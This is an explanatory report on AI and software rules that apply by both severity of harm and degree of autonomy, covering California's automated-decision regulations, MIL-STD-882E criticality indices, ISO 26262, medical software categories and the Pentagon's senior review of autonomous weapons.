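# AI rules that depend on both the severity of harm and the autonomy of the system

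## What does it mean for a rule to test both severity and autonomy?

Many rules on artificial intelligence (AI) apply only to systems that could do serious harm and that act with some independence from people. The US Department of Defense uses such tests to decide which weapons need extra approval. Legislators and regulators have built them into laws on advanced AI models and automated decisions, and AI companies use versions of them in their safety policies. Both tests are harder to apply to a particular system than they look.

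An imaginary company in California uses a program to score job applicants. If the company rejects everyone below a certain score and no person looks at the files, the program counts as "automated decisionmaking technology" under the California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026). From 1 January 2027 (announced in the agency's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy*, 2025), the company must tell applicants about the program before using it, explain its logic on request and, in many cases, let them opt out. If a recruiter instead reads each score together with the application and clicks "approve" or "reject", the company owes none of these duties, even though the program and its scores are the same.

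A recruiter's click is not enough to take a company outside the rule. Under the California Privacy Protection Agency's definition of human involvement, the recruiter must know how to interpret the score, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. A recruiter who clicks through a hundred files without opening them gives only nominal human review, meaning formal approval from someone without the time, information or authority to change the result. The rule still applies to that recruiter's company, though an outsider might have trouble telling it apart from one whose recruiters review the files carefully.

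California's test applies only when a system operates independently of people and makes a "significant" decision. According to Bloomberg Government's *California's ADMT Regulations Reshape the AI Business Landscape*, significant decisions are those that provide or deny lending, housing, education, work or healthcare. The test therefore doesn't cover a program that chooses which advertisements a person sees, even if nobody checks its choices.

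### Severity

Severity is how bad a harm would be if it happened. A severity threshold is the level of possible harm at which a rule begins to apply, and lawmakers can define it in several ways. California's Senate Bill 53 regulates frontier models (highly capable general-purpose models, which the state identifies by the amount of computation used to train them). *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in AGORA's database of AI laws, gives the bill's threshold as death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The privacy regulations list kinds of decision that they treat as serious enough, without setting a numerical threshold.

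The choice of unit matters because the units do not convert into one another. A hiring program that wrongly turns away 100,000 people kills no one, so a threshold in deaths would not cover it, but a threshold in people affected would. Severity can also be measured by reversibility. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), by Haining Zheng and colleagues at ExxonMobil, contrasts two AI agents, which are systems that use tools to take actions towards a goal. A person can undo a coding agent's changes to a stored program, but nobody can undo the effects of an agent's commands to an industrial chemical process. An irreversible action is not necessarily grave. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, estimated that 0.8% of the agent actions it looked at were irreversible, and its example was sending an email to a customer.

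Severity is also separate from probability, though the everyday word "risk" blurs the two. A system with a one-in-10,000 chance each year of killing 100 people has the same expected toll as one with a one-in-100 chance of killing one person, 0.01 deaths a year, but a severity threshold of 50 deaths covers only the first. Carefully drafted rules separate the two. In Senate Bill 53, the 50 people and the $1 billion measure severity, while the words "foreseeable and material risk" deal with likelihood. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive that governs American autonomous weapons, likewise lists them separately in its goal of minimising the "probability and consequences" of failures.

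### Autonomy

Autonomy is the degree to which a system acts without human direction or intervention, and an autonomy threshold is the degree at which a rule begins to apply. Autonomy has no unit comparable to deaths or dollars. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) found that the field has no standard way to classify or measure how autonomous an agent is. Drafters therefore use phrases such as "without human involvement", which can refer to what a system can do alone, what its operators permit it to do alone, or what it does alone in practice.

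Whether the Altius, a drone from the American arms company Anduril, counts as an autonomous weapon could depend on whether a rule considers what the drone can do, how it is marketed, or how it is used. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, it can carry out an entire mission by itself. Anduril has marketed it with an operator who supervises and can step in. In the field, the operator makes the final decision on every strike, according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive.

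A system's capabilities and its permissions can easily differ, because people decide what it may do. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), Feng, McDonald and Zhang describe one research agent handling the same request, about the economic impact of generative AI, at five levels of autonomy. The levels range from the user directing the work to the user only observing it, all with the same underlying model. The researchers conclude that autonomy is a design choice that need not follow capability. Permission also depends on where the system is used. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots, gives the example of a robot that can work unattended in a warehouse but does not thereby gain permission to do so in a care home.

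Zheng and colleagues turned this into a procedure. Reviewers first grade what the agent can do, from C1 to C5, which sets a ceiling on its permission level. They then ask whether the risk is acceptable at a given level, from A5 (people set policies and the agent runs within them) down to A1 (a person starts every task). An agent can score high on capability and low on permission, and the company reports restricting one of its own data-engineering agents this way.

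The autonomy users give a system in practice can differ from what it is able to handle. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks the user to approve each action by default, but users can switch this off. Anthropic found that users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval about 20% of the time, and that by 750 sessions the figure was above 40%. The longest stretches of unattended work nearly doubled between October 2025 and January 2026, from under 25 minutes to over 45. The rise was smooth across releases of new models, whereas gains in ability alone should have produced jumps. Anthropic interprets this to mean that the models could already handle more independence than users gave them, a gap it calls a "deployment overhang". The figures come from one company's products and are now almost a year old, but the gap matters for these rules because a test of ability would have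 missed the change in how people used the tool.

That is awkward because most autonomy evaluations measure ability, relying on capability benchmarks, according to the review *Defining AI Agents* (2026). Practice is probably closest to the danger, but it is the hardest of the three for an outsider to observe. Even Anthropic could not tell from its own traffic whether a customer's staff later reviewed an agent's work.

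Existing rules use different facts to judge autonomy. California's privacy regulations depend on practice, meaning whether the business actually decides without a person. The Department of Defense uses more than one kind of fact. It defines an autonomous weapon by ability, as any system that "can select and engage targets" without further intervention by an operator. But it exempts semi-autonomous weapons from senior review if they have no mode in which "they are intended to function" autonomously, and intention is much closer to permission than to ability.

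People often describe the human role by its place in a decision loop. A system has a human in the loop if a person must approve each relevant action before it happens. It has a human on the loop if it acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it, and a human out of the loop if nobody needs to approve or watch. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches these to the Pentagon's semi-autonomous, operator-supervised and fully autonomous weapons. A guided missile that steers itself to its target still has a human in the loop on this scheme, because the relevant action is choosing the target, which a person did.

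The same shift from having a human in the loop to having one on the loop occurs in office software. Anthropic's experienced users approved fewer actions in advance than newcomers did, but they interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of its turns compared with 5%. They had moved from checking every step to watching for trouble. It is debatable whether this is weaker oversight, but a rule based only on advance approval would treat it as weaker.

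### Combining the two tests

Severity and autonomy vary separately. Anthropic had Claude score nearly a million agent actions from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy, with the risk scale running from no consequences to substantial harm. Retrieving patients' medical records averaged 4.4 for risk and 3.2 for autonomy, while routine monitoring of computer systems averaged 1.1 for risk and 8.0 for autonomy. Only a few groups of actions scored high on both, and Anthropic suspects that many of the riskiest were tests or simulations. A drafter who cares about both has to decide how to treat systems that are high on only one.

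A rule can test both severity and autonomy in three basic ways. A conjunctive rule applies only if a system meets both thresholds. *FSOR Appendix B*, a set of replies to public comments by the California Privacy Protection Agency, describes such a rule, under which duties apply when a business uses the regulated technology and uses it to make a significant decision. A disjunctive rule applies if the system meets either threshold. A graded matrix sets the strictness of duties by the combination of severity and autonomy levels, rather than drawing a single line between covered and exempt systems. US military safety engineers have long used this approach for software. A score is similar to a matrix but merges both measures into one number.

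Suppose a regulator rates systems from 1 to 10 on each measure and sets the thresholds at 7 for severity and 6 for autonomy. System A proposes settings for a large chemical plant, and an engineer enters them by hand. System B sorts and answers routine office email without supervision. System C runs the valves of a chemical plant by itself. System D does the same job at a smaller plant but asks an engineer before most changes.

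| System | Severity | Autonomy | Severity AND autonomy | Severity OR autonomy | Severity × autonomy, cut-off 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 2 | exempt | covered | 18, exempt |
| B | 3 | 9 | exempt | covered | 27, exempt |
| C | 8 | 8 | covered | covered | 64, covered |
| D | 7 | 5 | exempt | covered | 35, covered |

The conjunctive rule covers only C. The disjunctive rule covers all four systems, including the email sorter. The score covers C and D, because D's severity makes up for the point it lacks on autonomy. A graded matrix could give every system some duty, such as record-keeping for B, independent testing for A and D, and approval before use for C.

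Oddly, the score ranks B above A, 27 to 18, although B's worst outcome is a lost email and A's is a chemical accident. Multiplying the ratings also assumes that an 8 is twice as much as a 4, which most people who fill in such scales wouldn't claim.

### Why lawmakers ask for both

The case for two tests starts from what a human check is for. Let p be the chance that a system makes a serious error, c the chance that a person catches it in time, and S the harm if nobody does. Then:

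expected harm = p × (1 − c) × S

Greater autonomy lowers c, the chance of catching an error, because, as Kasirzadeh and Gabriel point out, an agent can gain autonomy only if people direct or oversee it less often or less strongly. If the severity, S, is tiny, as with a spam filter, an uncaught error does little harm. If c is close to 1, grave errors rarely get through. A rule that requires both high severity and high autonomy therefore exempts harmless automation and ordinary tools. California's regulator exempts calculators and spreadsheets by name, provided that they do not replace a human decision.

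The other reason is cost, as regulators openly acknowledge. An earlier draft of the Californian regulations also covered technology that "substantially facilitated" a human decision. In its *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest*, the California Privacy Protection Agency explains that it narrowed the definition to a "higher-risk" use, without any human involvement, partly to make compliance simpler for businesses. In the same round, it tightened the severity test by removing insurance, criminal justice and essential goods and services from the list of significant decisions. It left itself room to revisit both changes.

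The formula supports the two tests only up to a point. For the same p, a system with S = 100 whose reviewer catches 90% of errors has the same expected harm as a system with S = 10 and no reviewer. A conjunctive rule exempts the first system because it has a reviewer, which is reasonable if the reviewer does catch 90% of errors but much less reasonable if the figure is 20%. *AI-GRACE* (2026), a framework for deploying agents in organisations, also warns that recommendations can have consequential effects even when the system executes nothing, as with System A.

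Under a conjunctive rule, lowering either measure removes the duty. System C falls outside the rule if its autonomy score drops from 8 to 5 or its severity score drops from 8 to 6. Lawyers already advise on this. The National Law Review tells businesses that with enough human involvement they can use decision-making technology in California and avoid the "burdensome compliance activities". Often that is what lawmakers wanted. A company that hires a trained reviewer, with time to read and power to refuse, has made its system safer as well as exempt. An organisation games the rule when it changes how it describes, configures or assesses a system so that the system falls outside the rule, without a matching fall in risk. On paper, it ends up with the same score as the company that hired the reviewer. Because one low score is enough, a company that wants to avoid the duty can lower whichever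 measure is easier to move, whereas a disjunctive rule would make it lower both.

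## How did safety engineers first grade software by harm and control?

Weapons engineers had to decide how much checking a program needed well before legislators turned to AI. The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), known to engineers as MIL-STD-882E, uses a matrix to grade software by the severity of harm and the software's degree of control. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons cites this standard. According to Smith (2012), in *MIL-STD-882E*, the drafters took the control categories from a 2010 handbook shared by the armed services and also drew on NATO guidance from 2008.

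The matrix is still in use. The Arnold Engineering Development Complex, an Air Force test centre, reproduces it in its rules, *The Department of the Air Force Mishap Prevention Program* (2026). The Pentagon officials DeLuca and Vega (2024) report in *MIL-STD-882E* that their department amended the standard in September 2023 to deal with harm to civilians. By then, a working group had begun to consider whether to revise, replace or cancel the standard, and it later listed 62 gaps.

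### From hazard to index

Engineers start with a hazard, meaning a condition that could lead to an accident, and give it one of four severity categories. "Catastrophic" begins at one death or a loss of $10 million, and it is the highest category even if a thousand people could die. "Critical" covers permanent partial disability, injuries that could put at least three people in hospital, or a loss of at least $1 million. "Marginal" begins at one lost working day or a loss of $100,000, and "negligible" is anything less.

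The engineers then put each software function in one of five control categories. The control category and the severity of harm together give a criticality index from 1, the strictest, to 5.

| Control category | What the software does | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | Controls hardware, with no assured way to detect a fault and step in before an accident | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
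| Semi-autonomous | Controls hardware, but independent safeguards have time to step in; or displays information on which an operator must act at once | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that someone or something else must complete, or informs critical decisions, with several independent safeguards for each hazard | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Influential | Gives an operator safety-related information, but the operator need not act to avoid an accident | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
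| No safety impact | Neither controls safety-significant hardware nor supplies safety-significant information | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Index 1 requires the team to analyse the software's requirements (what it should do), its architecture (how its parts fit together), its detailed design and its code, and to run in-depth safety tests. Index 2 drops the code analysis, and index 3 drops the design analysis as well. Index 4 requires only safety-specific testing. Index 5 requires nothing further once safety engineers agree that the function does not affect safety.

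A team can skip the required work, but it must record the resulting risk. If it leaves index 1 tasks undone, the risk is high, and the program manager must either pay for the work or prepare a formal acceptance of the risk. Index 3 requires less work, and leaving it undone is recorded as a medium risk. A representative of the people who will use the system must agree before anyone accepts a high or serious risk, but this agreement isn't required for a medium risk.

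When someone could die, autonomous and semi-autonomous software both get index 1. Adding an operator who can step in therefore doesn't reduce the safety work the team must do, but it could exempt the system under a rule that applies only when the potential harm is severe and the system is highly autonomous.

### Why the standard leaves out probability

The same standard has a second matrix, for accidents in general, that combines severity with probability. Engineers can estimate how often a pump fails by running many identical pumps until they wear out. Software fails because of coding errors rather than wear. An error is present in every copy from the first day and causes harm whenever the wrong combination of inputs arrives. The Department of Defense therefore concluded that historical data can't be used to estimate the probability that a single software function will fail, and used the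 software's degree of control instead.

Testing doesn't fill the gap either. In *MIL-STD-882E Software System Safety Tutorial*, the consultant Stuart Whitford (2015) quotes an interview with Watts Humphrey, a pioneer of software quality. Humphrey had asked Microsoft's Windows engineers what share of all possibilities exhaustive tests would cover in a large program. They guessed about 1%, which Humphrey thought was too high by several orders of magnitude.

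The Joint Services Software Safety Authorities' guide to applying the standard, *Software System Safety Implementation Process and Tasks Supporting MIL-STD-882E* (2018), tells engineers to assume that the software will fail. When they draw a fault tree, a diagram for working out the chance of an accident from the failures that could cause it, they set the software's probability of failure to 1, which means p = 1 in the earlier formula for expected harm. The expected harm then depends on the severity and the chance that nothing catches the error. The control category is a rough substitute for that chance.

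Suppose a single interlock, which fails once in 1,000 demands, is all that prevents a faulty command from causing an explosion. If we assume the software will fail (p = 1), the chance of an explosion is 1 in 1,000 per demand, however carefully the programmers worked. Adding a second interlock with the same failure rate lowers the chance to one in a million, but only if the two fail independently, which they don't if both read the same broken sensor.

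### When a lower index is earned

A hypothetical program controls the fuel valve of a jet engine on a test stand, where a wrong command could start a fatal fire. The program acts too fast for anyone to intervene, so it is autonomous. With a catastrophic hazard, that gives it an index of 1. The team then changes the set-up so that the program displays a recommended setting and a technician turns the valve. It reclassifies the program as "influential", and the index changes to 3.

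The standard itself does not require analyses of design and code at level 3. The Joint Services Software Safety Authorities list the tasks at each level in more detail. At level 1, engineers walk through the safety-critical code, inspect it for faults, and trace each safety function from start to finish to find unused code and unwanted entry or exit points. Level 3 requires none of this. It also drops the safety review of the user interface, which is odd because the program now affects the valve only through a screen.

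The tests become weaker too. For example, a program might be meant to permit a higher setting only if the pressure is low and the cooling is on, but a programmer has typed "or" instead of "and". Level 3 requires tests that run every statement at least once. A single test with low pressure and the cooling on would run this line, and the program would pass. Level 1 also requires tests in which each condition changes the outcome by itself, and those would expose the mistake.

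The reclassification is probably wrong anyway. If the technician must act on the display at once, and a wrong display would let the fire start, the standard's definition makes the program semi-autonomous, which puts it back at index 1. If several independent safeguards back up the technician, the program could be redundant fault tolerant, at index 2. Whitford points out that "influential" applies only to "safety-related" information, a term the standard reserves for marginal and negligible accidents. Taken literally, these definitions mean that no program can be both influential and catastrophic. The matrix still gives that combination an index of 3, which a team short of time could use.

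To be a real safeguard, the technician would need a pressure gauge that doesn't depend on the program, enough time to compare its reading with the one on the screen, and the authority to refuse. A mechanical relief valve would be better still. If the technician just copies the number from the screen, the program still controls the valve, with a short delay.

Whitford says what a team should document before it claims a lower category. For "semi-autonomous", it has to show how it would detect each failure and which independent mechanism would then limit the hazard. For "redundant fault tolerant", it has to name the redundancies and show how they deal with each type of failure. He lists nine types, including acting too early, acting too late and being unable to stop. Teams have to address each type because a safeguard against a valve opening too early may not help if the valve will not close.

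He also advises teams with index 1 functions to look for redundancy that would lower the index. His example is the Boeing 777, whose main flight software runs in three channels, each with three versions written in different programming languages. Lowering the index this way is legitimate because the team does less analysis in return for making the design safer.

An optional appendix to the standard gives a rough scale for rating a software defect by how many independent interlocks or human actions are left to prevent a catastrophic or critical accident. The risk is high with none, serious with one, medium with two and low with three. A technician who actually checks the setting counts as one, which lowers a high risk only to serious. The Arnold Engineering Development Complex further limits how much credit human checks get. It estimates the rate of human error in safety-critical work at between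 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10. Engineers there who rely on a person as a main safeguard may not rate an accident as rarer than "occasional", or one failure in 100 to 999 cycles.

It is hard to know how often teams stretch the categories. Whitford's *Software Safety Functionality Hazard Assessment* (2015) describes a related habit, though without figures. Development programs often stop analysing once they have assigned the index, then mark some requirements as "safety" and test those. Whitford considers this evidence of level 3 work at best. A team that has done this for an index 1 function must record a high risk. If it relabels the function as index 3, the same work may look complete, and the file no longer shows the high risk.

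Machine learning adds a difficulty that the 2012 text does not address. The main difference between index 1 and index 2 is code analysis, which is useful because people can work out what a program will do by reading it. A neural network's behaviour depends mostly on learned numerical weights, so even a flawless inspection of its code could reveal very little about what it will do.

### Cars and medical software

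Carmakers face the same problem, but their safeguard is the driver, who is less predictable. ISO 26262, the international safety standard for electronics in road vehicles, grades each hazardous situation on three scales. Severity runs from S1 (light or moderate injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal ones). Exposure runs from E1 to E4 and reflects how often a car is in a situation where the fault would be dangerous. Controllability is C1 if at least 99% of drivers would avoid the harm, C2 if at least 90% would, and C3 if fewer than 90% would.

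The sum of the three numbers determines the grade. A total of 10 gives level D, the strictest, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Anything lower needs only ordinary quality management. A steering fault on a motorway might score S3, E4 and C3, which makes it a D. If the manufacturer can argue that nearly all drivers would correct the steering in time, C3 becomes C1 and the fault drops to B, even though the steering system is unchanged.

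That claim, unlike the word "influential", includes a number that a manufacturer can test, but the test may need many drivers. If 20 out of 20 drivers cope in a trial, the manufacturer can conclude with 95% confidence only that at least 86% of drivers would. To support a figure of 99% at the same confidence, all the drivers in a trial of 299 would have to cope. The drivers in the trial must also be as attentive as those on the road, and labelling a system "driver assistance" does not ensure this.

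ISO 26262 and MIL-STD-882E also differ in what can lower a rating. ISO 26262 grades a system as if it had no built-in safety mechanisms, so a backup computer does not lower the initial grade, but a capable driver does. Under MIL-STD-882E, several independent safeguards can lower the index for a fatal hazard, but an operator alone cannot.

In 2014, the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national regulators, published a framework that categorizes medical software by the patient's condition and the role of the software's output. Category IV is the most serious.

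| Patient's condition | Software treats or diagnoses | Software drives decisions | Software informs decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
| Not serious | II | I | I |

The manufacturer's statement of what the software is for determines its role. A program that diagnoses strokes from brain scans would be in category IV. If the manufacturer instead says the output is for a doctor to consider alongside other evidence, the program could fall to category II. That is reasonable if the doctor has other evidence and uses it. In a hospital with no specialist on duty, doctors may follow the program just as closely under either description, and the framework has no measure like the 99% of drivers for checking whether they do.

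### The trouble with matrices

Sorting risks into categories loses information, and Louis Anthony Cox showed in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) that it can also rank them in the wrong order. He studied matrices of probability and severity, like the second one in MIL-STD-882E. With the example probabilities in the standard's appendix, that matrix rates a two-in-a-million chance of losing $10 million as a "serious" risk and a nine-in-1,000 chance of losing $900,000 as "medium". The expected losses are $20 and $8,100, so the lower-rated risk is about 400 times larger.

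Cox found that a typical matrix may correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than a tenth of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. When frequent harms tend to be mild and rare ones severe, as they often are, decisions based on the matrix can be worse than random.

Some of the distortion is deliberate. Many people would pay more to prevent one disaster than to prevent small losses with the same total, and the Arnold Engineering Development Complex says its uneven scale expresses "hazard aversion". In *Improving Risk Matrices* (2012), Levine recommended logarithmic scales, on which each step multiplies the probability or the harm by the same factor. These scales remove many of the reversals, but two hazards in the same box can still differ greatly.

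The software matrix avoids part of this criticism. The Department of Defense states that it is not an assessment of risk, since the index sets an amount of work and does not estimate expected loss. But people can still disagree about which category a hazard belongs in. Ball and Watt, in *Further Thoughts on the Utility of Risk Matrices* (2013), found that people gave the same hazards very different ratings, even after long reflection. For semi-autonomous software, someone has to analyse the code if the possible loss is $10 million, but not if it is $9.9 million. Figures can help resolve a dispute about the size of a loss, but whether an operator has "adequate" time to respond is much more a matter of opinion, and the developer has a financial reason to decide that the time is adequate.

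So it matters who assigns the category. Under the Joint Services Software Safety Authorities' guide, the developer proposes it, and a safety group on the buyer's side reviews and approves the analysis. This review is useful, but the buyer isn't neutral, because it may also be paying for the extra work and waiting for the weapon.

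## Which autonomous weapons need extra approval?

International law requires the same legal review for a new rifle as for a drone that picks its own targets. The United States also requires senior officials to approve some autonomous weapons before formal development begins and again before troops use them. Under the Department of Defense directive on these weapons, last revised in 2023, the need for approval depends on both autonomy and severity of harm. Severity depends on what the weapon attacks and what kind of force it uses, with no threshold for the number of deaths.

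### The legal review for every new weapon

The legal review comes from Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. When a state party studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, it must determine whether international law would prohibit the weapon's use in some or all circumstances. This duty applies regardless of how autonomous the weapon is or how much harm it is expected to cause.

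A government can still do the legal review badly, since it examines its own weapons and does not have to publish the result. Its lawyers also consider a narrower question than a safety engineer would. They check, for example, whether troops can direct the weapon at military targets and whether it causes unnecessary suffering, but a weapon that passes both checks can still break down often. Autonomy makes the legal question harder because the answer depends on where the weapon operates and for how long. For example, a drone that attacks anything shaped like a tank may be lawful over an empty desert but unlawful over a town where it could mistake tractors for tanks.

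The United States has not ratified the protocol, but the directive and other department policies require its armed forces to carry out a legal review of every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon they buy or modify. The additional senior review covers far fewer weapons.

### How the American directive sorts weapons

Whether a weapon needs senior review depends first on whether the directive covers it. The directive excludes cyberspace capabilities, unarmed platforms, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers by hand, mines, unexploded ordnance, and anything that isn't a weapon system. Several of these exclusions are easy to explain. An unguided shell, for example, doesn't select targets. The cyberspace exclusion is harder to reconcile with a concern about harm, because it depends on the type of weapon rather than how many people it could kill. A program that spreads through an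 enemy's power grid and selects on its own which substations to shut down could cut off power to hospitals, but it would not need this review.

If the directive covers the weapon, the official next asks whether the weapon is autonomous, meaning that it can select and engage targets by itself. Having a supervisor who can stop the weapon doesn't change the answer, because the directive classifies "operator-supervised" weapons as autonomous. Supervision matters only at the next step, when the official checks the list of exemptions.

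| What the directive exempts | What the operator must do | Limits on target and force |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous weapons with no mode meant for autonomous use | Select each target or specific group of targets | None: the weapon may use lethal force against people |
| Static defence of installations with personnel, or defence of platforms with personnel on board | Supervise, with the ability to step in and end an engagement | Materiel targets only, in local defence against time-critical or saturation attacks |
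| Defence of remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels on operational deployment | Supervise, with the same ability | Materiel targets only |
| Autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force | Nothing further after activation | Materiel targets only, in line with the department's separate policy on non-lethal weapons |

The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons depends only on autonomy. A guided missile that could kill hundreds of people is exempt as long as an operator picked its target. The exemption for non-lethal, non-kinetic force depends on severity, so a device that disables drones' electronics is exempt even if it works unsupervised. The exemptions for supervised defence depend on both autonomy and severity, and also require a defensive purpose.

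The whole test fits in one line. Let A mean that the weapon is autonomous, S that an operator supervises it, M that it attacks only materiel, D that it serves one of the listed defensive purposes, and N that its force is non-lethal and non-kinetic. Then:

senior review = A and not (S and M and D) and not (N and M)

A gun on a crewed ship that fires automatically at incoming missiles while a sailor watches is exempt from senior review because the sailor can stop it, it doesn't target people, and it is used for defense. It would need review if the navy removed the sailor's ability to stop it, reprogrammed it to fire at people, or used it to hunt enemy vessels. Any one of these changes is enough, so this exemption is fairly demanding. The semi-autonomous exemption is much easier to meet because it has only one condition.

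This is close to a conjunctive rule, since a weapon needs the review only if it is high enough on both autonomy and the directive's version of severity. But "materiel" is a crude measure of severity. In American military usage it means equipment, including ships, tanks and aircraft, whether or not anyone is inside, so a weapon that shoots down a crewed bomber is attacking materiel even though it kills the crew.

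In Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries mistakenly shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. This was nine years before the first version of the directive, but supervised air defence is the sort of use it now exempts from extra approval. There is a good argument for the exemption, because when missiles are seconds away, waiting for an operator's approval could get everyone on the ship killed. But a supervisor is also least likely to catch a mistake in those seconds. The directive allows that risk because the weapon protects people, so the exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles, added in 2023, is harder to justify. It protects equipment, and unlike the exemption for crewed platforms, it isn't limited to local defence against urgent or overwhelming attacks.

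### When has an operator chosen the target?

The most important phrase in the directive is "selected by an operator", because it determines which weapons qualify for the semi-autonomous exemption. An operator may select an individual target or a "specific target group". The directive's examples of such a group are a particular flight of aircraft, formation of tanks or flotilla of ships. A general class of targets, such as one model of tank, does not count, so if an operator tells a drone to destroy any T-72 it meets, the drone is autonomous.

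A group of targets can move after the operator selects it. Just Security describes a swarm of drones sent after a formation of tanks that aerial reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover, which raises the question of whether the swarm may search for them one by one. In 20 minutes at 30 kilometres an hour, a tank could travel up to 10 kilometres from where the operator last saw it, so it could be anywhere in a circle of about 314 square kilometres. That area may also contain other tanks, or vehicles that only look like tanks. The operator approved an attack on one formation, but the swarm would be deciding which vehicles belonged to it. The directive doesn't set a time limit or maximum area beyond which the operator's selection expires.

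For some missiles, the classification at launch depends on how troops use them. The directive counts "fire and forget" missiles, which lock on to a target after launch, as semi-autonomous if troops follow procedures that make it likely that the missile's seeker will detect only the selected targets. The missile can't distinguish a tank its operator selected from any other tank. It is therefore semi-autonomous when troops launch it at the right moment towards a lone formation, but it would effectively be selecting its own targets if they launched it into an area where they merely expected to find tanks. This is a sensible way to treat weapons that armies have used for decades, but it means an inspector could not classify the missile from its hardware alone.

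After a battle, outsiders have even less evidence of how autonomously a weapon acted. A 2021 report to the UN Security Council said that the Kargu-2, a Turkish attack drone, was used in Libya against convoys and retreating fighters without a data link to its operator. Some analysts concluded that the drone had acted fully autonomously, according to Just Security. Its manufacturer, STM, disputes that and says an operator is meant to carry out precision strikes from start to finish. The drones that Ukraine used against Russian airfields in June 2025 are also hard to classify. Operators selected the final groups of targets on their screens, but after losing the signal the drones could keep flying, pick out and prioritise targets, and detonate. Under the American definitions, these could well be semi-autonomous attacks on specific target groups.

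### Weapons that could act alone

Some weapons, like the Altius drone, can complete an attack by themselves but have an operator who makes the final decision. Because the directive defines autonomous weapons by what they can do and semi-autonomous weapons by what they are intended to do, the same drone could meet both definitions.

The directive requires senior review for a weapon with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes, even if troops expect to use only the semi-autonomous one, unless its autonomous use falls under another exemption. A manufacturer therefore can't avoid the review by adding a semi-autonomous mode and promising that troops will use only that mode.

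The safeguard works only if someone recognises that the weapon has an autonomous mode. Suppose a drone's software could run the whole attack, but the manual describes a single procedure in which an operator confirms each strike. The program office might conclude that the drone has no intended autonomous mode. That conclusion seems fair if the confirmation step is built deep into the software and a unit in the field can't remove it. But if a small update would remove the step, the drone is much closer to having a second, unlisted mode.

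Several other provisions make the exemptions harder to exploit. Department guidance must require officials to document why a weapon is exempt, once before formal development and again before fielding. Commanders need specific approval to use or modify an exempt weapon in a way that falls outside its exemption. Turning an existing weapon into an autonomous one triggers the senior review unless an exemption applies. A unit that switched off the confirmation step without approval would therefore be violating department policy.

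But all of them depend on people inside the department. A working group of representatives from policy, engineering, legal, testing and military offices can advise on whether a weapon needs senior review, but it does so at the request of the responsible military leaders. People running a program who are confident in their own classification have no obvious reason to ask for this advice, and they have reasons to avoid the review, which takes time and could end in refusal.

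### Two approvals and a waiver

A weapon that needs senior review is reviewed twice. Before formal development, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve it. Before fielding, the same approvals are required, except that the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment decides in place of the under secretary for research and engineering. Both reviews are in addition to the department's ordinary weapons procedures.

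At the first stage, the officials mainly check the design and the plans. They have to verify that the design lets commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and that the weapon will keep to the time and area its operators intended. If it can't, it must stop the attack or get more input from them. The officials also consider the risk to people and things that aren't targets, the testing plans, and a preliminary legal review. At the second stage, they need evidence that the weapon, its controls and its operators' training work as planned. They also need a finished legal review and proof that engineers can reprogram the weapon fast enough to correct unintended behaviour.

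The directive requires testing to meet a standard "consistent with the potential consequences of an unintended engagement", so a weapon whose mistakes could destroy a hospital should face harder tests than one that might damage an empty truck. This requirement scales with severity, although the directive otherwise sorts weapons into covered and exempt. MIL-STD-882E also grades testing by severity, but it lists tasks for each level, whereas the directive lets the officials decide how much testing is enough.

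A new version of an approved weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ so much that the old approval no longer covers it. When engineers retrain software often, it may be hard to tell when small updates add up to a substantial difference. The directive partly addresses this problem by requiring tests of further changes even when no new senior review is needed.

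In cases of urgent military need, any of the four officials may request a waiver from the deputy secretary of defence. The waiver can remove both senior approvals and the checks that go with them, but not the legal review or the general testing duty, which appear elsewhere in the directive. The directive does not define "urgent military need" or restrict it by the number of lives at stake or a time limit.

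*Notification of waivers under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, a section of the U.S. defence act for fiscal year 2026, requires the secretary of defence to notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of each waiver. The notice must include the reason for the waiver, a description of the weapon, and the waiver's expected duration. It must be unclassified, though the secretary may add a classified annex.

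The new reporting duty gives officials who want to avoid attention a reason to argue that a weapon is semi-autonomous rather than request a waiver, even though requesting the waiver is more honest. A waiver request for an autonomous weapon leads to a letter to Congress, while classifying a similar weapon as semi-autonomous leads only to an internal department document.

### What the public knows about the reviews

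The public has no current count of weapons that have gone through senior review. The Congressional Research Service gave none in its March 2026 update, and reported that senior defence officials had not publicly confirmed whether the United States had lethal autonomous weapons or was developing them. A separate law requires the secretary to send Congress a comprehensive report on the approval and deployment of these weapons every year until the end of 2029, and the 2026 act requires those reports to cover legal reviews too. The reports should give some members of Congress a count, though not necessarily the public.

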